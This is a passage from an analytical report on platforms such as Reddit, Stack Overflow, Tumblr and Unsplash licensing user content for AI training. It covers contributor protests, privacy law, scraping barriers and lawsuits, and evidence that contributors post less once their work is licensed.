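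Chandrasekar later told ABC News that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds", out of 100 million users. That comparison makes the protest look smaller than it was, because most of those users only read. A fairer comparison would be with the people who regularly write answers, but he did not say how many there were. He also had an interest in making the protest sound small.

Even so, the protest could hardly have damaged the archive. If 300 people had each defaced 100 posts and nobody had repaired them, that would have affected 30,000 posts, or about 0.05% of the 59 million in the announcement. The damage would have been worse if those posts were the best answers on their subjects, as some of the defaced posts were. But Stack Overflow keeps every earlier version of a post, so moderators could easily restore the text, and a developer with an older copy of the archive would already have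 had it.

The main risk to AI systems was in display use. A product with a live feed could have fetched a defaced answer during the hour before moderators restored it and shown a programmer a protest message instead of working code. A later bulk copy for training would have contained the repaired version.

The suspensions settled what would happen to the old answers, but contributors angry about the deal could still stop writing new ones without breaking any rule or appearing in Chandrasekar's count. Andy Rotering, a software developer who had used the site daily for 15 years, told ABC News that the company "could be inadvertently hurting its greatest resource".

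### Tumblr and WordPress.com

Tumblr and WordPress.com users learned about the planned sale in late February 2024 from 404 Media's report on the leaked Automattic documents. According to the report, an employee had written that an initial collection of Tumblr posts from 2014 to 2023 wrongly included some that were never meant to be public. These included private posts on public blogs, posts from deleted or suspended blogs, and unanswered questions sent to bloggers.

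It was unclear whether Automattic had sent any of this to a buyer. If it had, users could not have opted out, because the setting did not exist when the employees collected the posts. The mistake also shows that a licensed dataset can include text its contract does not cover. A buyer would have received the posts from the company entitled to share them, under a contract that covered public writing, and would have had no easy way to tell that some of the text was private.

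Automattic introduced the opt-out on the day the report appeared. Tumblr users spread instructions for finding the setting, which they had to change separately for each blog. Some artists and writers said they would delete their work or leave. Automattic does not seem to have published how many people opted out.

A high number of opt-outs would be easier to interpret than a low one. People who search through a menu to keep a blog out of AI training almost certainly object to it, while those who leave the setting alone may approve, may not care or may never have heard of it. Tumblr opened in 2007, and many of its old blogs belong to people who no longer log in. An opt-out leaves all their public posts available for sale, whereas an opt-in would exclude them.

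### Does the defence of the answers justify the sale?

Stack Overflow had a good reason for restoring the answers, because deleting an answer can also erase other people's work. A typical answer has one main author, but others may have corrected its code, added a warning about a newer version of the software or pointed out a security problem in the comments. Stack Overflow's moderators argued that posts are part of a collective work and that authors can remove them only in exceptional cases, as The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reported.

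Deleting answers was a bad way to put pressure on OpenAI because most of the harm would have fallen on other programmers. Someone trying to fix a failed database might find the right question on Stack Overflow but a protest message in place of the solution, while OpenAI could still have the solution from an older copy.

But this argument supports keeping the answers online, and the protesters mainly objected to the sale. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* described users who felt the company was exploiting their data without their consent. Stack Overflow could have restored every answer and still let users exclude their work from the paid feed. Calling the answers collective work also makes it harder to explain why one company should receive all the money for them.

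The company's best reply on consent is that its contributors chose a licence that lets any business copy and reuse their answers. Many were proud to have agreed to this. Excluding their answers from the paid feed would also have achieved little, since OpenAI could have found them in a free copy.

This reply is a much weaker answer to complaints about credit. Contributors agreed to commercial reuse on the condition that re-users name them, and a good reputation on the site had helped some of them get a job. Stack Overflow promised credit for answers that were displayed, but not for answers used in training. A contributor could therefore accept the licence and still believe that the company had sold their work without the credit the licence required in return.

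Reddit has less need than Stack Overflow to argue about credit, because its users gave up their right to it in the terms of service. Consent is a bigger problem for Reddit, because people don't post in a forum about alcoholism to build a public library of answers, as a Stack Overflow contributor might. The terms make the sale of posts lawful under copyright, at least in the United States, but they are poor evidence that contributors knew about the sale or would have agreed if asked.

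### What other contributors think

The protesters were few and unusually committed, and there is little good evidence about everyone else. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University and helps to moderate Reddit's AskHistorians forum, told ABC News that the "vast majority" have no idea that companies are using their data. She said more people feel helpless than protest, because their only real alternative is to stop taking part in communities they value. This was her impression, and she gave no figures.

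Concern about attribution is evidently much more common among developers than willingness to deface an answer. More than 65,000 developers took part in Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, though not all answered every question. Asked which ethical issues around AI concerned them most, 65% chose missing or incorrect attribution for sources of data, second only to the spread of false information at 79%.

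The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about the deals. First, its respondents volunteered, and many of them use the site without writing for it. Second, the question was about AI in general, so a developer who ticked "attribution" might want links in ChatGPT's answers without objecting to the contract with OpenAI, or might object to any training at all.

A better survey would draw a random sample of people who had posted in the past year, tell them what the platform had sold and ask whether they would have allowed it. It would also need to ask about specific kinds of writing, because the same person might let a developer train on an answer about spreadsheets but not on a post about a miscarriage.

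### The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 14 March 2024, before it went public, Reddit received a letter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Axios' *FTC launches inquiry into Reddit's AI deals, ahead of IPO* (2024) reported that the FTC was conducting a non-public inquiry into the "sale, licensing, or sharing of user-generated content" for training AI, and that Reddit expected the agency to ask for documents and a meeting.

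The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A month before the letter, the agency had warned that a company might break these rules by quietly changing its terms so it could use existing data for AI.

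Reddit has a fairly strong answer to that charge, because its licence was already very broad before the AI boom. The company revised its user agreement in early 2024, but The Stack found similar wording in previous versions. A case for unfairness would need another basis, such as the difficulty of avoiding a use that nobody could have foreseen when they posted. The FTC would then have to show that selling public posts did substantial harm, which is not easy if the buyers follow Reddit's privacy rules.

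Reddit said it was not surprised by the inquiry and did not believe it had done anything unfair or deceptive. Reddit's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its report for the quarter to June 2025, still mentioned the letter but gave no outcome. The passage repeats the previous annual report almost word for word, so it is weak evidence that FTC staff were still working on the matter. An inquiry like this can end without a public announcement.

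The inquiry had no visible effect on data licensing. Reddit went public the following week and signed a deal with OpenAI two months later.

### Deletion rights in Europe

People in Europe have a stronger basis for objecting, because a copyright licence does not settle privacy questions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. As Oh and colleagues explain, this includes public social media posts, even with usernames removed, because writing habits and forum memberships can still identify somebody. A company that uses the posts therefore needs a legal basis under the GDPR as well as permission under copyright. Private companies usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own purposes against the rights of the people concerned.

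The regulation also gives contributors a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. They can use it if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, or if they object to the use and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. A platform could cite this exception to keep a useful technical answer online, but it would be harder to apply to an old post about the writer's health.

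Erasure can affect data that a platform has already delivered. A company that erases personal data must tell everyone to whom it has disclosed them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A platform cannot find everyone who copied a public post, but Reddit would have trouble making that excuse about Google and OpenAI, which receive its data under contract. Once told, each buyer must decide whether it has its own legal basis for keeping the post.

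Stack Overflow's usual compromise is to leave an answer online and remove its author's name. Readers keep the answer and the author gains some privacy, but the answer may not be anonymous, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence in an older copy of the site and find the name beside it. Removing the name may be enough for some answers, depending on what they reveal and how easily someone could trace them.

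The possible fines are large enough for a platform to take these requests seriously. Reddit's annual report for 2024 lists the right to be forgotten among its legal risks and gives the maximum fine as €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Four percent of Reddit's 2025 revenue of about $2.2 billion would be about $88 million, more than Google reportedly pays Reddit in a year. Regulators rarely impose the maximum and would be very unlikely to do so over a single mishandled request.

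So far, regulators have mostly won people a way to object, without making companies ask them first. The clearest test came in 2024 with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, although it planned to use its users' posts to train its own models, not to sell them. ABC News reported that Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta to stop or be fined 50,000 reais ($8,820) a day, and that Meta had paused similar plans in Europe. Brazil lifted its order that August after Meta agreed to notify users and make objecting easier. In May 2025 Meta began training on Europeans' public posts and offered a form for people who wanted to refuse.

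European law is least settled on models that have already been trained. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case separately. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators could order the developer to erase the training data or even the model. Erasing a model would be an extreme response to one contributor's erasure request, so the contributor can more realistically expect the post to disappear from the site and from the buyers' files.

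## How platforms shut out developers who do not pay

A developer has little reason to pay for posts it can copy from a public web page. A platform with open pages can still charge for convenience, as Wikimedia does, but that brings in far less than Reddit's contracts. To charge Reddit's prices, a platform has to make free copying difficult, unreliable or legally risky.

Platforms struggle to block only scrapers because readers use the same pages. A program that imitates a browser can retrieve any post that a person can open in one. Most barriers therefore let some scrapers through and stop some people who have nothing to do with AI. Reddit has restricted access to its site in stages, and it gave scraping as a reason for most of them.

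| Date | What Reddit closed or plans to close | Who else loses access |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Free heavy use of its API | Makers of phone apps, researchers |
| July 2024 | The site, to most crawlers | Search engines without an agreement |
| August 2025 | Everything but the homepage, to the Internet Archive | Historians, journalists |
| July 2026 | The old version of the site, to logged-out readers | People with simple or old browsers |
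| November 2026 | RSS feeds, which deliver new posts to other software | People who follow forums in a feed reader |
| From late 2026 | Most browsing without an account, starting with tests | Casual readers |
| March 2027 | What remains of the public API | Small apps and bots that do not move to Reddit's own system |

The dates for the feeds and the API come from Reddit staff announcements quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026).

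### Crawler instructions

The weakest barrier is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists which crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically) may visit and which pages they should leave alone. An owner can ask every crawler to stay away with two lines, `User-agent: *`, which means all crawlers, and `Disallow: /`, which means the whole site. The file cannot block a crawler, so each crawler's operator decides whether to obey it.

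Reddit announced in June 2024 that it would tighten its robots.txt file, and from July the file disallowed most crawlers. 404 Media reported that month that recent Reddit posts no longer appeared on Bing, DuckDuckGo or Mojeek, a small British search engine, though Google still showed them. Reddit denied that its Google contract was the reason, and said that some search engines would not make enforceable promises about using its posts for AI. Either way, a search engine now needed an agreement with Reddit to list new posts, and Mojeek has far less to offer Reddit than Google does.

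Many other sites added similar instructions in these years, but the instructions only stop operators who choose to comply. A search engine that obeys Reddit's instructions loses access to its posts, while a scraper that ignores them can keep collecting posts unless the site has some other way to stop it.

### Terms for APIs and data dumps

An API gives a platform more control, because the platform can make each program identify itself, count its requests and cut it off. Reddit's 2023 terms also barred API users from training models on posts without permission from the rights holders. Such terms restrain companies that value their relationship with Reddit or fear a lawsuit, but do little to stop those that skip the API and copy the web pages.

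Researchers lost more than most scrapers did. Many had relied on Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit posts, until Reddit cut off its access in May 2023 and then restored it only for moderators. Pushshift often captured posts before users or moderators removed them, which made it useful for studying moderation. But it also kept people's deleted posts in circulation, so Reddit had a valid privacy complaint. Reddit later restored some access through a programme to which academics can apply, but Reddit decides who may study it.

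Since 2009, Stack Exchange had regularly published "data dumps", files containing the network's public questions and answers. For years, anyone could download them from the Internet Archive without an account. The company quietly stopped the uploads in spring 2023. Members noticed in June, when the next dump failed to appear, and the company resumed publication after they protested.

In July 2024 Stack Exchange moved its data dumps to its own site. Users had to log in, download the file for each community separately, and confirm that they were not downloading it to train a large language model. The company reserved the right to refuse future dumps to anyone who passed a file on for that purpose.

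Members objected that the Creative Commons licence forbids people who share the material from adding restrictions of their own. The company could reply that it threatened only to withhold future downloads, which the licence doesn't oblige it to provide. The members' other objection is harder to answer. They saw the dumps as insurance, because they could use them to rebuild the site elsewhere if the company failed or mistreated them. They can't rely on that protection if the company can refuse to hand out the dumps.

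Volunteers wrote software to collect the separate files and uploaded the combined dump to the Internet Archive, as the licence allows, so a developer could still get the data without ticking the box. But the change made the data worse. The paper on the Common Pile, the openly licensed corpus, reports that the new files lacked many questions that were still on the site, and that files for closed communities were no longer available. The corpus therefore combines a volunteers' copy from December 2024 with the last official dump.

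### Technical blocks

A platform can also refuse requests that look automated. It can show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software), limit how many pages one internet address can fetch, or check whether a visitor's browser behaves like an ordinary one. Scrapers respond by spreading their requests over thousands of addresses and imitating browsers more closely. These measures make scraping slower and more expensive, but they also hinder people who use shared networks or browse with scripts turned off.

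AI developers blocked by a platform may still be able to get its posts from copies held elsewhere. In August 2025 Reddit said it had caught AI companies taking its posts from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The Verge, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reported that Reddit had decided to stop the Archive from saving threads, comments and profiles, leaving only the homepage. A year earlier Reddit had named the Archive among the good-faith users who would keep their access. Reddit's complaint was partly about privacy, since the Wayback Machine can preserve a post after its author deletes it.

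A saved homepage shows which headlines were popular on a given day but not the discussions under them. If somebody edits a post in 2027, a historian may have no independent copy to show what it said in 2025. Without dated copies held by outsiders, it is also harder to show that a text existed before a particular chatbot did, or before a company started paying people to plant recommendations. Google and OpenAI may have dated copies, but the public cannot consult them.

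In July 2026 Reddit began to require a login for Old Reddit, the plainer design that some long-time users prefer. Cole K (2026), in *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe*, quotes Reddit's explanation that logged-out use of the old site was "a significant source of abusive scraping". Cole K wondered why, if that was the reason, the new design was still open to logged-out visitors. Three months later Reddit announced a plan to restrict logged-out access to the new design as well.

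### Why Reddit sues over contracts and locks

Platforms can sue developers whose scrapers get past technical blocks, and the threat of a lawsuit may persuade other developers to pay. Reddit sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in a San Francisco state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Anthropic said it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself.

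Reddit made five claims against Anthropic, all under California law. The main one is breach of contract. Reddit argues that Anthropic accepted its user agreement by using the site and then broke the agreement's ban on scraping. The other claims are unjust enrichment, interference with Reddit's servers, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition.

Reddit did not sue Anthropic for copyright infringement because, for most posts, it can't. In the United States, only a copyright's owner or exclusive licensee may sue over copying, and Reddit has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts. Contract claims also have an advantage for Reddit because fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Anthropic could therefore lose the contract claim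 even if it persuaded a court that training on posts is fair use.

That would give Reddit more control over the posts than their authors have, which is the main reason to think copyright law should override such claims. Congress deliberately included exceptions in its national rules on copying, and they would have little effect if any website could cancel them in its terms of service.

The Copyright Act therefore overrides a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. A claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

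A website's terms can restrict copying, access or both. Suing a visitor for breaking a rule such as "do not copy our recipes" is very close to suing for copyright infringement. A bot can exceed a limit of 100 page requests an hour without keeping a copy of anything, so a claim over that limit is about something other than copying. Reddit's user agreement has both kinds of restriction, and each side emphasises the kind that helps it. Anthropic told the court there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. Reddit says its case is about how the bots gained access, the load on its servers and the privacy promises it made to users.

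Earlier rulings give Anthropic some support. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a song-lyrics site that accused Google of copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, much as Reddit does not own its users' posts. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against the scraping company Bright Data, reasoning that X was trying to create a private copyright system for posts its users owned.

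Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court, but Reddit won its return to state court in March 2026, when Judge Trina Thompson found that every claim required proof of something beyond what a copyright claim requires. Her order contains strong statements, including that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but as Rijo explains, it rests on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. She was deciding only which court should hear the case, and judges must resolve any doubt about that in favor of the state court.

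Anthropic then raised the same objection in state court. Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Judge Harold Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument at a hearing on 12 August but gave no hint of how he would rule. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The case against Perplexity and the scraping firms

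Reddit's second lawsuit, filed in New York in October 2025, concerns text that the defendants took from Google. The defendants are Perplexity, an AI search company, and firms that supply scraping tools or services, including SerpApi and Oxylabs. Reddit alleged that SerpApi's software collected excerpts of Reddit posts from Google's results pages and that Perplexity used them in its answers.

Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity displayed the contents within hours. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) also alleged that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit sent it a letter telling it to stop. If that is true, the letter did not stop Perplexity. Perplexity answered that it did not need a training licence because it summarises and cites Reddit discussions but does not train models on them. That reasonably describes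 display use, though Reddit sells licences for display too.

A contract claim would have been difficult here because the defendants had allegedly visited Google's site, not Reddit's. Reddit relied mainly on a provision of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids people to bypass a technical lock on copyrighted work. "Any person injured" can sue under that provision, so Reddit does not have to own the posts. The lock in this case is SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated visitors off its results pages.

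SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that anyone with a browser may read. Judge Paul Engelmayer disagreed in a ruling at the end of July 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary of the decision, reports that he compared SearchGuard to a front door that recognises the faces of residents and stays shut for everyone else. The comparison works well enough for bots, but if other courts adopt it, a CAPTCHA on a public page could become a legally protected access control, and a researcher who gets round it might be liable along with the scraping firm.

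Engelmayer also accepted that Reddit had plausibly lost money, because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's incentive to buy a licence as other AI companies had. But he dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, ruling that copyright law overrides them, although Thompson had allowed claims with the same names to proceed in California. The two judges were answering somewhat different questions about different facts, but their decisions leave platforms unsure how far they can rely on state law.

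Reddit's circumvention claim is probably weakest on permission. Under the DMCA, the lock, here Google's SearchGuard, has to operate with the copyright owner's authority. Users who write posts have to pass that authority to Reddit through the user agreement, and Reddit has to pass it to Google through a contract the public has not seen. Engelmayer found this plausible for now. A California court had dismissed a similar case that Google brought against SerpApi, because Google said too little about its licences. Google revised its complaint, and in August SerpApi (2026) argued again that an undisclosed agreement with Reddit does not show that any copyright owner authorised SearchGuard.

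Masnick and Cushing, in *Reddit stories*, a collection of posts from the technology blog Techdirt, raise the more basic objection that Reddit is suing over text its users own, which the defendants took from another company's website. The DMCA's wording may allow this, but the case is very different from the DVD piracy that people usually associate with the law. Still, such claims are advancing in court. In October 2026, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, another federal judge let YouTube creators proceed with a suit accusing ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, of bypassing YouTube's protections to collect training videos.

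Engelmayer's ruling lets three of Reddit's six claims proceed, including the main one about bypassing SearchGuard, but Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

### Reddit's login wall

On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026) lists his four reasons: a better experience for users, a better advertising business, safety regulation and the protection of Reddit's data. Huffman wrote that "the vast majority" of unauthorised copying happened through pages open to logged-out visitors, but he gave no figure.

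Reddit might well have done this without a licensing business. In *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, Fischer (2026) reports that Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, said logged-in users are about five times as engaged as logged-out ones. Advertising also brings in far more than licensing, so the plan is weak evidence of how much Reddit expects to earn from its data.

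Reddit planned to begin testing an account requirement outside the United States before the end of 2026, but it did not say in which countries. Users would not have to give their real names. The homepage would stay open, and people who followed a link from a search engine or a friend would still see the linked content. Reddit had not decided what else logged-out visitors could read.

A login makes scraping harder because the platform can tie every request to an account and close an account that opens, for example, 50,000 threads in a day. A scraper can register more accounts, but that takes effort and leaves traces. A login also strengthens a contract claim, since everyone with an account has agreed to the terms. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid Bright Data from scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out.

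A scraper can exploit the exception for visitors from search by pretending to have followed a search result and collecting threads one at a time. If Reddit removed the exception, it would lose more search traffic, a loss it already complains about. Reddit also has to keep threads visible to Google's crawler for them to appear in search results. The wall may therefore hinder small scrapers more than Google, with which Reddit is negotiating.

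Logged-out visitors made up 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026, or about 60%. Many of them read one page and leave, so they may hardly notice the login requirement. But some future contributors start out as readers without an account. Sarah Gilbert, the Cornell researcher and AskHistorians moderator, expects the requirement to discourage future contributions, according to Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026). The tests may not show whether she is right. Huffman told Fischer that Reddit would track how many visitors log in, but someone can create an account just to read a thread.

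### The platforms' defence

Privacy is the best argument for the barriers. A licensed buyer of Reddit's posts has to respect deletions, while a scraper has made no such promise and may not know that a post has been deleted. Engelmayer noted that people write more candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility when they can delete their posts later. This argument supports control over who holds the posts, but it does not explain why access should depend on payment, since a researcher could accept the same deletion rule without paying.

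Bots also place a real burden on servers. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that they caused at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Open RSS defends feed readers in *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit*, but concedes that badly built programs fetching Reddit's feeds can strain even a large site. It doubts that ending the feeds will solve the problem, and a bot that loses a compact feed may load full pages instead, which would strain Reddit's servers more. Server load is an especially poor reason to restrict data dumps, because a developer who downloads one file has no need to request millions of pages.

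Platforms also complain of free-riding, since they pay to run the sites and scrapers compete with the developers who bought licences. Wikimedia can bear some free-riding, but it relies mainly on donations, which Reddit can't do. Heer responds that Reddit will not compensate the users whose contributions it is protecting. This weakens Reddit's claim to be defending the people who wrote the posts, though it doesn't make scraping fair to Reddit.

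The barriers have little effect on Google and OpenAI while their contracts last. Other large developers that copied Reddit before 2023 still have the old posts and lose access only to newer ones. A university group that starts building a model in 2027 may have access to neither. A cheap licence from Reddit might not help such a group, because builders of fully open models want to publish their training corpus so that others can inspect it, and Reddit's licences restrict what a buyer may do with the posts.

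## Whether people contribute less when their work is licensed for training

The protests at Reddit and Stack Overflow involved few people, and they can't show how many others wrote less, because people who stop answering questions over a deal rarely say so. Economic theory helps explain why people write for strangers and what might make them stop. The best evidence comes from a photography site where, in 2020, a database query selected almost at random whose work went to AI developers.

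### A model of who answers

In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, University of Toronto economist Gans (2024) considers a site like Stack Overflow whose answers train an AI that then takes over many of the questions. Gans concludes that later AI systems will probably still have new material to learn from, despite some commentators' fears that they would not.

In his model, a user posts a question and one contributor, picked at random, sees it. That person can answer it or leave it. If they leave it, some time passes and another randomly picked contributor sees it. Every contributor benefits a little once an answer exists, whoever wrote it, so each is tempted to leave the work to somebody else. The model uses these symbols:

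- V is the value of an answer to all the site's users. α, which is less than 1, is the fraction of that value each contributor feels as a benefit of their own.
- u is the private reward for writing the answer personally, such as enjoyment, reputation points or a better chance of a job.
- C is the cost of answering that everyone faces, which reflects the general difficulty of the question.
- c is one contributor's extra cost. It is low for someone who fixed the same bug yesterday.
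- F(c) is the share of contributors whose extra cost is c or less.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is what a benefit one period from now is worth compared with the same benefit today.
- ĉ is the threshold. Contributors whose extra cost is at or below ĉ answer, and the rest don't.

A contributor who answers gets αV + u − (C + c). One who leaves the question gets only αV, and gets it later. To see how much later, let W be the value of waiting at the moment the next contributor sees the question. That person answers with probability F(ĉ), and otherwise everyone waits another period, so W = F(ĉ)αV + (1 − F(ĉ))δW. Solving for W gives F(ĉ)αV / [1 − (1 − F(ĉ))δ]. Since the next contributor is one period away, waiting is worth δW today. A contributor exactly at the threshold gains as much by answering as by waiting:

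αV + u − (C + ĉ) = δF(ĉ)αV / [1 − (1 − F(ĉ))δ]

If users can try a free AI first, they post only the questions it can't handle. Gans treats questions with a low extra cost as easy, so the AI answers those with a cost up to some level a. The chance that the next contributor answers a posted question then drops from F(ĉ) to F(ĉ) − F(a). This makes waiting for someone else less attractive, so the threshold ĉ rises and contributors answer questions they would previously have left alone.

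A licensing deal that offends contributors lowers u, and the threshold falls with it. People who took pride in helping other programmers may enjoy it less when a company sells the result.

A numerical example shows how the two changes combine. Suppose extra costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so F(c) = c, with αV = 0.7, C = 0.5, u = 0.3 and δ = 0.5. Without AI, the equation simplifies to 0.5 − ĉ = 0.7ĉ / (1 + ĉ), which gives a threshold of about 0.33. The table also covers an AI that handles costs up to 0.2, a drop in u to 0.1, and both together.

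| Case | Threshold ĉ | Costs at which people answer | Chance that a contributor answers |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| No AI, u = 0.3 | 0.33 | 0 to 0.33 | 33% |
| AI, u = 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.39 | 19% |
| No AI, u = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0 to 0.19 | 19% |
| AI, u = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 6% |

The second row is the basis for Gans's optimism. People and the AI together answer questions up to 0.39, whereas people alone stopped at 0.33, so some harder questions now get answered. But the width of the range that people answer has shrunk by 42%, from 0.33 to 0.19. On average, about five contributors now see a posted question before one of them answers it, compared with three without AI.

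Whether this is good for training data depends on what a developer needs. Gans counts every question up to 0.39 as handled, including those the AI answers, but a developer learns little from its own model's answers. The best argument for his view is that the lost human answers are the easy ones, which the archive already contains many times over, while the answers between 0.33 and 0.39 are new. That is a fair description of a settled subject, but in programming, a new version of a library produces thousands of easy questions that nobody has answered before. Gans takes the AI's reach as given, but in practice it depends partly on people having written about the new version somewhere.

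The fourth row is worse for Gans's conclusion. When u drops to 0.1 in a world with AI, the human band shrinks to 0.06, and a question passes about 17 contributors before anyone answers it. The threshold of 0.26 is lower than the 0.33 that people reached without AI, so both the amount of human writing and the difficulty of the questions answered have fallen. With these numbers, the gain from AI is already gone once u falls from 0.3 to about 0.21.

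Gans writes that "user repugnance" at giving contributions to commercial AI companies could lower u enough to reduce the supply of training data and harm users overall. He also notes that a site which loses too much traffic may be unable to pay its fixed costs. His main result, that the arrival of a chatbot need not deprive future models of training data, holds u constant, so it doesn't cover a deal that contributors resent.

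As the second and third rows of the table show, an AI that takes the easiest questions and a deal that lowers u can reduce the number of human answers by the same amount. A researcher who only counted answers could not tell which had happened. They would have to look at the difficulty of the questions people still answer, since the AI leaves people with the hard questions, while a drop in u makes them give up the hard questions first.

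### The Unsplash release

Unsplash is a stock-photo site with about 6 million pictures from some 360,000 contributors. Its licence lets anyone use the pictures for free, even commercially, without naming the photographer. Its contributors had therefore given up more rights to their work than Stack Overflow's had, which makes their reaction to AI training more interesting.

Unsplash released two datasets in August 2020. The Lite dataset contained 25,000 pictures that anyone could use to train commercial AI. The Full dataset covered the whole site but was only for non-commercial research, and Unsplash reviewed each application for it. Contributors received no payment and could not opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues downloaded nearly all of the Lite pictures in 21 minutes on an ordinary laptop, according to *AI and the Dynamic Supply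 of Training Data*, the 2025 revision of their 2024 Unsplash study.

#### How the pictures were chosen

Unsplash's selection of pictures was fairly close to random, which reduces the risk of a biased comparison. Companies usually choose data for a reason, and if Unsplash had picked its most popular photographers, a later fall in their uploads might only have shown that popular photographers tire of the site. Unsplash's head of data gave the researchers the database query he had used. It looked for pictures that were still available, that the site's editors had picked for display, and that image-recognition software was more than 90% confident showed "nature". The query stopped at 25,000 pictures and did not specify an order, so the database returned whichever ones it found first.

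The researchers checked whether a picture's popularity, its age, the photographer's past activity or the software's confidence score predicted the picture's place on the resulting list. Only the confidence score did, and it explained almost none of the variation.

The study uses difference-in-differences to compare 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the Lite dataset with 3,754 who had eligible pictures that the query left out. It follows both groups from 18 months before the release to almost three years after it.

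#### How much uploads fell

Before the release, photographers in the dataset uploaded an average of 2.9 pictures a month. Afterward, they uploaded about 1.1 fewer a month than the comparison group's trend implied, a reduction of 37% or 38%. The share who uploaded anything in a given month, previously 26%, fell by 7 percentage points. The gap between the groups had not changed significantly in the 18 months before the release.

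The effect grew from about 34% until August 2022 to 49% afterwards, when the image generator Stable Diffusion became public and newspapers began to write about AI art. The earlier figure probably better reflects the effect of the release itself, because the later one may include some alarm about image generators, which professionals are likely to have felt more than hobbyists.

The comparison has a weakness because the query selected pictures at random rather than photographers. A photographer with 50 eligible pictures had many more chances to be in the dataset than one with a single picture. Before the release, photographers in the dataset were uploading about two and a half times as much as the comparison group (3.4 pictures a month against 1.3, according to the averages behind the study's main graph). If uploads in both groups had later fallen by a fifth for an unrelated reason, the first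 group would have lost 0.7 pictures a month and the second 0.3, and the difference of 0.4 would have been wrongly counted as an effect of the release.

Peukert and colleagues checked their main result and found that it barely changed when they gave less weight to photographers with many earlier uploads. A statistical model based on proportional changes gave a broadly similar result, although it was sensitive to a few very prolific people. Two broader comparison groups gave larger effects, of 47% and 50%.

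The most persuasive check uses Instagram, where 1,084 of the photographers also had accounts. They did not post less there as their Unsplash uploads fell, as they should have if they were tiring of photography or taking fewer pictures during the pandemic. A general loss of enthusiasm is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the check leaves out many of the most active users because the researchers could collect only each person's 20 most recent Instagram posts. The photographers did not post more on Instagram either, though some may have sent their pictures to other sites.

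#### Who reacted, and who left

Photographers who advertised on their profiles that they were for hire cut their uploads by about 1.6 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for the others. Those with professional equipment also cut back more than those without. The study reports both differences in pictures rather than percentages, so some of the gap may exist only because professionals upload more to begin with.

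People with a single picture in the dataset reduced their uploads by 22%, and people with several by 45%. Peukert and colleagues take this as evidence that photographers knew their work was in the dataset. Many probably did know, because Unsplash had announced the release on its blog and sends members a newsletter by default. But people with several pictures had been uploading more than three times as much before the release than those with one, so the doubt about the overall comparison applies here too.

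Online comments from the time fit the idea that money was part of the reason. On the camera site DPReview, one commenter called the release "just predatory". A hobbyist on PetaPixel, another photography site, disagreed, saying they liked having somewhere free to publish. These two comments don't show how common such views were.

Few people closed their accounts. By May 2023, about 4.5% of photographers in the dataset no longer had any pictures on the site, compared with 3.8% of the others. The difference is small, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the fall in uploads. (The study's discussion of its results reverses the two rates, but its regression table and abstract both show that photographers in the dataset left more often.) Individual pictures show the opposite pattern. Over the same period, Unsplash lost about 7% of the pictures in the dataset and 9% of comparable ones.

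The photographers mostly left their existing pictures up and uploaded fewer new ones. This is a sensible response to a public dataset, since deleting a picture doesn't remove the copies that developers have already downloaded.

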